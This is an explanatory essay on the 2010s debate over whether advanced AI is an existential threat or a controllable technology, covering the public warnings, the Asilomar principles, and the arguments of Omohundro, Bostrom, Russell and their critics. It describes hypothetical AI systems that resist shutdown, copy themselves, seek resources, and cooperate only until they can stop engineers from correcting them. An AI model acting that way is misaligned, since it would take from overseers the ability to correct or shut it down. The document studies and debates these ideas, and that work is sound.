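# Existential threat or controllable technology: the AI risk debate of the 2010s and its nuclear comparison

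## How the argument became public, 2014 to 2019

The AI risk debate of the 2010s was a public argument over whether advanced artificial intelligence might destroy humanity or whether people could manage it as they manage other powerful technologies. Specialists had discussed the question for decades. In 2014 it reached newspapers, television and social media, after an Oxford philosopher published a bestseller on the subject and several famous people issued warnings. People on both sides used nuclear comparisons, which are arguments about AI that draw on the history of nuclear physics, weapons, power or arms control.

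### Terms and starting point

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild, but a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey of expert opinion, uses a slightly wider definition, which covers any kind of intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". That definition comes from a book by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher at the center of the events of 2014.

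Human-level AI is harder to define. Roughly, it is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When Müller and Bostrom polled researchers in 2012 and 2013, they avoided the phrase because it provoked resistance. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", a system that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert still replied that they could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that it might have been better to specify "most". Other surveys used different thresholds, so a forecast of human-level AI means little unless one knows which definition the respondents were given.

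Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, called this the value alignment problem in 2014. He compared failure to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that Bostrom directed, reprinted the passage to describe its own position.

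In 2014, AI could do a number of separate tasks, each with its own program. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, credited the field with "remarkable successes" in speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote that a program that labeled a picture, in English, as a baby with a stuffed toy did much better than practitioners would have predicted. He nonetheless called his essay "Mistaking Performance for Competence". It appears in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on alignment. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) explained that translation programs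 matched new documents, phrase by phrase, against an enormous store of translations by humans. The output was readable and useful, if not always correct. Lanier listed fully driverless cars and full conversation among the things that AI promoters kept promising too early. No program beat a professional at the board game Go until 2015, and chatbots that converse fluently did not reach the general public until the end of 2022.

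The worry about such machines is much older. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue the purpose its makers gave it rather than the one they intended. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, credit him with stating the problem clearly. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that once a machine was cleverer than any person, it could design still cleverer machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Müller and Bostrom recount a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines ultimately taking over human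 affairs, about half thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

### Warnings and replies in 2014

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote with Russell in the British newspaper *The Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last. In *Superintelligence*, published in Britain by Oxford University Press on July 3, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to control. On August 2 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Metz (2018) reproduced the post in the *New York Times* article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. By August 18, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Superintelligence on NYT bestseller list* (2014),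 the book ranked among the top 25 nonfiction e-books in the United States, ahead of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Musk's recommendation may well have helped, though nobody can say how much.

In October Musk told students at MIT that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and likened building it to "summoning the demon". The Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* reports that he left to a standing ovation. It also includes a prediction from Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, a London start-up that Google had bought earlier that year for $400 million. He predicted that machines would learn "basic" vision, sound processing, movement control and language by the end of the decade.

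The first prominent reply came from Lanier, on November 14. Irritated by news reports about Musk and Hawking, he talked for an hour to John Brockman, who ran Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers address one another and an educated public. Lanier argued that a mythology about AI did more damage than any algorithm could. Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words, and eighteen people responded, including Brooks, Russell, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the geneticist George Church. On November 18, MIRI published *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), complaining that some contributors had misunderstood the standard case for concern and had probably not had time to read Bostrom.

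People in organizations concerned with existential risk quoted Russell's comment on Edge more than any other. He asked AI researchers to change their field's goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He also wrote that no one in the field wanted to regulate basic research. On December 8, 2014, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Russell advised, passed the comment on to another audience in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*.

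On November 19 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto with four Facebook colleagues, including Yann LeCun, the head of its AI laboratory. According to Metz, the hosts tried to convince Musk that he was wrong, and he answered, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving car.

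In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2015 that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". The skeptic Michael Shermer cited the remarks of Musk, Hawking and Gates together in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* in March 2017. Many people came to know the debate through these short warnings from three famous men.

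### Meetings, a letter and a laboratory, 2015 to 2017

Meanwhile, AI researchers had begun to discuss the matter among themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark and others had founded in 2014 to reduce existential risks, held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. No journalists attended, and the participants agreed not to share each other's remarks without permission.

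The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the conference program, which was less apocalyptic than one might expect. A morning of overview talks was followed by four main sessions. One covered jobs and the economy. Another covered law and liability, and there the organizers remarked that if driverless cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. Hassabis and others spoke in a session on how and when human-level AI might arrive. Bostrom and Musk spoke on Sunday afternoon in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with a panel that included DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

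An open letter followed at once. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated January 11, reports more than 70 signers, including the president of the main association of AI researchers and all three founders of DeepMind. The letter is four paragraphs long and mild in tone. Its signers expected progress to continue, thought the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable", and recommended research to ensure that AI systems benefit society and do what people want. The letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence. An attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), gave examples of worthwhile research. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, noted that these included legal and ethical questions about such weapons.

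Over 8,000 people eventually signed the letter, and the Future of Life Institute now counts more than 11,000 signatures. Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and Yudkowsky signed, but so did LeCun, who had argued against Musk over dinner, and Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and later became one of the sharpest public critics of talk about superintelligence. The mild wording surely helped, since signers only had to agree that research on making AI safe and useful was timely, not that AI might end humanity.

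On January 15 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute as grants for research along the lines of the letter. In December 2015 Musk, the best-known person warning against the technology, joined Sam Altman and several researchers in announcing OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory that he was helping to fund. Metz describes its aim as creating superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control.

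Technical progress then intensified the argument. On January 27, 2016, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Leading researchers had expected this to take another decade, and two weeks earlier LeCun had said it was unlikely that such a machine existed. A few months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade. That autumn, Etzioni debated Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe in *MIT Technology Review* over whether experts saw superintelligence as a threat.

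The Future of Life Institute held a larger meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where geneticists had gathered in 1975 to consider the dangers of their own work. The aim was to find out whether AI researchers had a shared view at all. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organizers reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, drew up a list of principles from the points of overlap, and revised it after surveying the attendees. Small groups at the meeting then criticized the list and sometimes wrote rival versions of a principle, and the organizers polled everyone on every version. The 23 principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported became the Asilomar AI Principles. The institute reports 5,720 signatures for them.

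Most of the principles concern fairly ordinary matters, such as privacy, shared prosperity and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. Under one, designers should ensure that highly autonomous systems act in line with human values, a goal also known as alignment. The last five appear under the heading "Longer-Term Issues" in a California resolution reproduced on LegiScan. In these, the signers advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI and held that advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth".

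Researchers differed even over principles that had ninety percent support. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle about upper limits but disliked it because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He worried more about lost jobs and terrorists using AI than about a machine turning on people by itself. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville liked the principle because cryptography researchers also prepare for the worst case. Metz describes a panel at the meeting where nine people were each asked whether superintelligence was possible. The first eight said yes. Musk, who went last, said no, and the audience laughed because everyone knew he was joking.

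### The quarrel of July 2017

On July 15, 2017, Musk addressed the governors of the American states at their meeting in Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk answered that robots would do everything better than people, and called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to WNCW's public radio report *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face as* (Morris, 2017), published in *Fortune*, reported that he wanted the government to step in quickly and oversee the technology. The letter of 2015 had asked for research, but Musk was now asking for government oversight, and doing so before a new kind of audience that had the power to make law.

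Zuckerberg answered eight days later, on Sunday, July 23, in a live Facebook video from his backyard, where he and his wife were barbecuing. He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called such talk "pretty irresponsible". The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* also quotes him as saying that anyone who argued against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses for the sick. Early on Tuesday, July 25, Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

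The whole exchange was only a few sentences on each side. White used it in *The Musk/Zuckerberg Dustup Represents a Growing Schism in AI* to divide the field into pessimists, represented by Musk, and optimists, represented by Zuckerberg. But White added that both camps expected AI to have a tremendous impact on jobs.

The argument continued in March 2018 at a private Amazon conference in Palm Springs. Brooks debated the writer Sam Harris, who feared that an arms race would leave too little time to build superintelligence safely. "This is something you have made up," Brooks told him. Etzioni then took the microphone and attacked Harris for three minutes. In April, Zuckerberg acknowledged to Congress that many AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand".

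Russell's *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, made the case for concern to general readers and proposed a remedy. The blog Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) argued that the book was important partly because of its author. Skeptics could dismiss Bostrom, a philosopher, as an outsider, but Russell had written the textbook from which AI researchers learned their subject.

### The two positions

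Proponents of the existential-threat position argue that advanced AI could escape human control, with irreversible results, and that work to prevent this should therefore start well before such systems exist.

In the 2010s, people who took the controllable-technology position saw AI as a technology that humans make, with dangers that ordinary engineering, law and institutions could handle. They generally thought alarm about extinction was premature, and some thought it drew attention away from more immediate harms.

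People disagree about whether the participants in the debate really divide along this line. Lanier, whose essay began the public reply to Musk and Hawking, did not fit comfortably in either camp because he thought that "the whole basis of the conversation is itself askew". Hassabis, who was building the technology, told Metz in 2018 that both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme.

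## The case that advanced AI threatens human survival

Musk and Hawking mostly gave their warnings in a sentence or two, which left little room for reasons. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had set out the core of the argument behind such warnings in 2008. Bostrom turned it into two general theses in 2012 and expanded on them in *Superintelligence*. Russell condensed the argument into a few paragraphs on Edge in November 2014.

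The argument is that a more capable AI is one that is better at choosing actions that score well on some objective, and that objective may leave out things people value. On this view, whatever the objective, a capable system will usually score better if it keeps running and controls more resources, so it will tend to seek both. If it is capable enough, people may be unable to undo what it does.

### Omohundro's chess robot

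Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. When he presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, he used chess as his example because nobody thinks of it as dangerous (transcript in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Unless its designers were very careful, he said, a chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting anyone who tried to turn it off, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources.

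He defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, regardless of how engineers built it. A chess-playing robot can't play once someone turns it off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly against its goal. Computing time, energy and matter all help it play more or better chess. A faster algorithm would improve every game, so the robot has reason to rewrite its own software. But a careless rewrite might change its goal, and a robot that no longer cared about chess would play less of it, so it also has reason to protect that goal. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states each of these points as a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help, then you should try to get more resources.

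Omohundro thought that sufficiently powerful AI systems of almost any design would end up like this, and he relied on a theorem from economics. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. According to the expected utility theorem, others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it were maximizing the average value of some such function. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy driving in circles. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for such faults in itself and remove them. Bostrom was more cautious, pointing out that an agent loses little by holding a few inconsistent beliefs if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker.

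Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This qualification is important because it leaves open how hard they would be to counteract. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He remarked that most people file their tax returns for good reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

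No chess program of 2008 behaved this way, because such programs searched through board positions and had no representation of the computer they ran on or the people who could unplug it. Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that, like his robot, have a model of the world that includes themselves. In 2008 nobody had such a system capable enough to test the argument on.

### Any goal at any level of intelligence

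In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) separated two claims that Omohundro had run together. One, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Knowing how intelligent an agent is therefore does not tell you what it wants. An extremely intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or make paperclips. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like these than one with human values.

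Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine could still devote itself to making paperclips, although many people feel that a truly intelligent being would see that the goal is not worthwhile. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom allowed that it might be, but replied that the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, a machine could fall short of full rationality and still be very good at achieving its goals.

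The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely, or that engineers can easily install whichever goal they like. Bostrom also allowed some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His colleague Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both in theory and as physically possible machines. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, on which almost any goal and any level of intelligence are compatible in every environment, from a weak one, on which there is always some environment where they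 are. It gives counterexamples only to the strong version. The weak version is enough to show that intelligence does not guarantee good behavior, but it gives no reason to expect that the AI systems people build will have bad goals.

Some critics reject the separation between intelligence and goals. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" and the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. This describes animals well but is less clearly relevant to machines, which people design and train for their own purposes. The objection may have more force against today's language models, which learn from human writing, than against the machines Bostrom imagined. He allowed that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives.

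Michael Cannon and Vincent Müller, who had surveyed AI researchers with Bostrom, objected in 2021 that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A superintelligence is supposed to have general intelligence, which would presumably include the ability to reflect on its own goals, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at achieving goals. Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument was still well worth taking seriously, though he admitted that some questions would remain open if there are objective moral truths. An AI that can reflect on its goals may still keep them, because it would have to judge them by some standard, and the obvious one is the goals it already has.

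### Why different goals lead to similar behavior

Bostrom called his other claim the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Some instrumental goals would help with almost any final goal, so he argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He discussed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources.

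Bostrom argued that giving the machine a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, would not necessarily avoid the problem. After making them, a machine that maximizes its chance of success could count them again in case it had made a mistake, and then check the counting. Each test would add less certainty than the one before. But if the machine had no better use for its resources and acquiring more had no drawback, it would keep testing and keep acquiring resources for further tests.

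He qualified the thesis considerably. An agent with good advisers may not need to become more intelligent. It might even change its final goals, for example so that others could trust its promises. An agent with rivals of similar strength may find that expansion is not worthwhile. The thesis applies most clearly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and even then we can use it to predict what the machine would seek but not which actions it would take.

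These ideas also explain why the harm might be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, but they might not get to correct a superintelligence after it fails. A superintelligence whose goal was to calculate pi would cooperate with people as long as it expected to get more digits that way. If it later came to expect more digits without people than with them, Bostrom wrote, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its earlier good conduct would have been little evidence of how it would behave later, and by the time the engineers realized this, it would have a reason to prevent them from correcting it and, perhaps, the power to do so.

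### Russell and the missing variable

Russell's comment on Edge opened with a story about the physicist Leo Szilard and the nuclear chain reaction. It then described how the AI field had tried for decades to build machines that make better decisions, meaning decisions with a higher expected score on a function that a human designer has presumably specified. Russell saw two difficulties with this, and the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* quotes both. First, the function may not match human values, "which are (at best) very difficult to pin down". Second, a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire materials and computing power, simply because these help it "to succeed in its assigned task".

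He also argued mathematically that when an objective depends on only some of the world's many variables, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad for them.

For example, suppose an AI runs a factory and can set the speed of the machines, *x*, anywhere from 0 to 10. Output is worth 10*x*, and running the machines does damage, such as pollution, worth *x*². The designers told the AI to maximize output but left the damage out of its goal, so it chooses *x* = 10. Output and damage are then both worth 100, and the net value is zero. The best speed for people is *x* = 5, where output is worth 50, damage is 25, and the net value is 25.

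Nothing in the factory has malfunctioned. The AI maximized the objective it was given, which pushed the one quantity the objective left out to its maximum. Suppose engineers then improve the AI so that it can run the machines at any speed up to 20. It chooses 20, output rises to 200, damage rises to 400, and people are 200 worse off than if the factory had never opened. The objective and the speed that would be best for people are the same as before, so the AI's greater capability alone turned a worthless factory into a harmful one.

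Russell was right to write "often" rather than "always". In the factory, damage is extreme because it rises with output. If the two were unrelated, the AI would have no reason to do more damage. The danger is therefore to things that people value, that the designers forgot to include in the objective, and whose protection would conflict with it. For a system that acts in the whole world, the list could be long, because almost everything uses space, energy or matter that might serve some other purpose.

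Russell doubted that anyone could write a complete list of human values. In a conversation with Steven Pinker that the Future of Life Institute published after Russell's 2019 book, he said that people list the things they argue about, such as schools and hospitals. They leave out the color of the sky because nobody can change it, but many people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

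### Pinker's objection

Pinker made the best-known objection on Edge in 2014 and repeated it the next year in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, writing that predictions of disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (Pinker, 2015). He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal and does not supply the goal: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his view, humans want to dominate because natural selection shaped them in competition for mates and resources, and nobody needs to build the same desires into a machine. He found it telling that people predicting disaster never imagined an AI that developed "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no wish to kill anyone.

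Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of MIRI, answered Pinker within days in MIRI's reply to the Edge contributors. He welcomed Pinker's agreement with the orthogonality thesis. Pinker's remark that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" was indeed more or less what Bostrom had claimed. Muehlhauser also agreed that AIs shouldn't be imagined as megalomaniacs, but he argued that taking over the world would be "a really good idea for almost any goal function". A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would do best by turning all available resources into computers and removing anyone who might interfere. He quoted his colleague Yudkowsky, who had written that the AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

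This answers the charge about alpha males. Pinker had explained why a machine would not want power for its own sake, but Muehlhauser's argument concerned wanting power as a means to another goal.

Pinker returned to the subject in his conversation with Russell, this time to dispute the claim about self-preservation. He said it was fallacious to think that every complex system must work for its own survival. His iPhone did nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings to defend the colony. Neither example contradicts the claim. The claim does not apply to an iPhone, which does not choose its actions by predicting how they will serve a goal. The bee fits the claim, because survival is only a means, and an agent will give it up when its death serves the goal better.

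His other, more serious argument was that the frightening stories all involve a machine with a single goal, whereas engineers design even a car for more than speed, giving it brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. A machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell called the distinction between one goal and many "a complete red herring". A system with many goals must still weigh them against one another when it acts, which produces a single ranking of possible futures. Even an objective with a thousand terms may leave out a million others.

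Russell is right about the logic. The factory's designers could add terms for noise, electricity and wages, and the AI would still ignore pollution. But he does not answer Pinker's practical point that competent engineers, though they may still leave things out, are unlikely to forget that people should stay alive. For the argument to succeed, engineers must either leave out something that matters enormously or fail to build it into the machine reliably.

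### What the argument does not assume

Many critics attacked assumptions that Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had not made, including assumptions about machine consciousness. Russell told readers of Edge that he worried only about machines making very good decisions, not about their becoming conscious. Shermer argued that a superintelligence would need emotions to be evil. Torres (2017) replied in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to hit its target.

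An advanced AI would not have to be malicious to threaten human survival. Torres compared humanity to an ant colony on a building site. The construction workers do not hate ants, but they bulldoze the colony because it is in the way of the houses they want to build.

The physicist Lee Smolin complained on Edge that those worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Muehlhauser replied that he and Bostrom did not think AI progress was exponential in general. They expected human-level AI later than most leading AI scientists did, but they wanted work on the problem to begin because they thought the work would take decades. Russell later made the same point by saying that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on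 a solution. According to Slate Star Codex, his 2019 book does not depend on a sudden leap in capability, though Bostrom had given that possibility a good deal of attention.

### The weakest premise

The argument does require a machine that pursues goals in the world and has a great deal of power to pursue them with. It also requires a premise about how far such a machine would go, and this is the weakest part. Bostrom argued that because certain things would help most agents, many agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that showing power would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent will seek it. An argument about human survival must also show that the agent will seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad notes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he were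 certain to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a mathematical model to defend part of Bostrom's claim. If we know nothing about what an agent wants, we can treat its goals as random, with each outcome equally likely to be its favorite. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One door leads to a room where the agent can still choose between two of them, and another leads straight to the third. The agent's favorite lies behind the first door two times out of three, so an agent with random goals will usually keep its options open. Power, in the sense of having more options, is therefore useful for most goals.

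Tarsney also proves that the result has limits. In many situations, nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its goals, and then the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In the extreme case, if a position would let the agent bring about any outcome, no other position can be better for it, whatever it wants. The reasoning therefore works best for the superintelligence without rivals that Bostrom had in mind, and much less well for the ordinary systems that would come before it. Engineers also train systems to do what people want rather than choosing goals at random, and Tarsney is unsure whether doing this reliably will be hard.

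The outcome therefore depends largely on how wrong the objective is. Suppose the designers of the factory, which has a top speed of 20, count half of the damage. The AI now maximizes 10*x* minus half of *x*², so it chooses a speed of 10 instead of 20. People end up with no net benefit, instead of being 200 worse off. A partly correct objective prevents most of the harm in this case. Torres expected a partly correct version of human values to help less, and compared those values to a telephone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you do not reach someone who is ninety percent like your friend. Nobody has shown whether the factory or the telephone number is the better comparison.

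Thorstad thinks that small alignment errors are likely but enormous ones are not. A machine that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly threaten human survival. In one of Russell's examples, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, and asked whether it would consider giving people tumors. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about how a far more capable system would behave when acting rather than answering questions, since a system can know what people value without being guided by it.

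The people who made the argument did not claim it proved catastrophe was likely. Muehlhauser wrote for the World Economic Forum that his points "alone don't establish" a serious existential threat, because the technical problem might be easier than it looked, or the world might cooperate to solve it, as it did with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Russell told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because there would probably be early warnings and people would act on them. But he thought people could act only if someone had first described how things might go wrong.

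### What they asked for

In 2014, those who saw advanced AI as a threat wanted more research on making it safe. Omohundro had ended his talk by asking designers to build human values into AI systems along with intelligence. Muehlhauser complained that thousands of researchers and officials were working on climate change but only a handful on the safety of advanced AI, and he wanted more of the best people to move into AI safety. Russell considered a ban on basic AI research neither feasible nor sensible, given how much good AI could do. He wanted his colleagues to treat alignment as part of their ordinary work, and he expected that even fairly simple machines in people's homes and streets would need it.

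His own proposal, in his 2019 book, was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine would instead aim to satisfy human preferences without knowing for certain what they were, and would treat what people said and did as evidence of them. If told to make paperclips, it would judge it very likely that its owner wanted a few made from the metal on the table and very unlikely that the owner wanted the whole planet turned into paperclips, and it would ask if unsure. Its uncertainty about what people wanted would also lead it to let them switch it off.

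The difficulty is deciding which preferences the machine should consider possible. Slate Star Codex repeats an example from the book in which a robot has good evidence that someone values a paperclip at 80 cents. In fact, the person values it at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot's designers didn't allow for that possibility, the robot will never discover it, however much evidence it has. But if they allow for every possibility, the robot can conclude only that this person valued a paperclip at 80 cents at eight minutes past midnight on January 14, while standing in the bedroom. Russell acknowledged in 2019 that no working system could yet solve this kind of problem.

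## The case that AI is a technology people can control

Russell wanted engineers to redesign machines because he expected capable ones to resist correction. Others thought control would be much easier, but for different reasons. Some argued that AI could not be dangerous in the way Bostrom described, because intelligence does not bring desires or power. Some argued only that AI was not dangerous yet. Others accepted that AI has serious dangers, as cars and electricity do, but thought people could manage them. Writers on both sides often failed to distinguish these claims, although each needs different evidence. For example, a technical breakthrough could refute the claim that AI is not dangerous yet without refuting the claim that people can manage its dangers.

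### Tools without intentions

Brooks co-founded iRobot, the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (November 2014), he told worried readers to relax. He thought they had mistaken real progress on one part of intelligence for progress toward a mind with intentions. The progress came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on many examples. A trained network could tell whether a picture showed a cat, but according to Brooks it did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It could not explain its answer or work out what would follow if the answer were false, and it did not want anything.

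Brooks offered the Roomba as perhaps the robot with the most volition in the world. It came out on schedule, found its way around moved furniture, and avoided falling down the stairs. When it sensed dirt, it circled the spot until it detected no more. Yet it treated people like any other obstacle and had no concept of a house. A malevolent AI would need intentions, a deep understanding of the people it had to outwit, and hands or tools better than theirs. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch, which engineers had only just managed after a century of flight. He expected that a malevolent AI would most likely take centuries, and wrote that with spectacular luck, 30 years of work would produce an AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

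The usual reply to Brooks, that an AI need not be malevolent to do great harm, is true but leaves much of his argument standing, because even an indifferent machine would have to understand people to outwit them. In 2014 no machine came close, so Brooks had a good argument that AI was not yet dangerous. Much of that argument no longer holds, because language models have since acquired a good deal of what he found missing. They can explain how cats differ from salamanders, give reasons for an answer and reason about hypothetical cases. These abilities came largely from more data and computing power, which Brooks had doubted would be enough. Robots have improved more slowly. In November 2026 Robohub reported that the AI100 study still counted embodied AI, or AI that acts through a body, among the open grand challenges.

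In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), Brooks called "intelligence" a suitcase word, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which people pack many meanings. Etzioni had already objected to one of those meanings in December 2014, when he complained that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". In his view, a very clever computer would still have no will of its own and would not start inventing goals. Either trait can exist without the other. A computer virus spreads without anyone's help and has almost no intelligence, while a chess program can beat every human alive and does nothing until someone starts a game. In MIT CSAIL's *Remarks on AI* (2017), the head of MIT's AI laboratory similarly called AI "just a tool" that is not inherently good or bad.

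In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) lists his own reply to Etzioni, which covers timelines and instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot shows why instrumental convergence matters here. The robot resists being switched off even though it never invents a goal of its own. It needs only the freedom to choose its own steps in a world it can affect.

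Etzioni's distinction is still useful because it suggests a way to stay safe. Engineers could build very intelligent systems that only answer questions, and leave people to act on the answers. But they may not, since a system that carries out a task saves more labor than one that only gives advice.

### Lanier's killer drones

Lanier thought people should worry about the weapons an AI program might use rather than the program itself. He asked his listeners to imagine a cheap assassination drone that anyone could make on a 3-D printer. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print so many drones that nobody can find and stop them all. In the other, an AI program takes over the printers and sends out the same drones. Lanier thought it made no difference which happened, because the drones kill people in both cases, and if there were enough of them, a purely random process could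 launch them with the same result.

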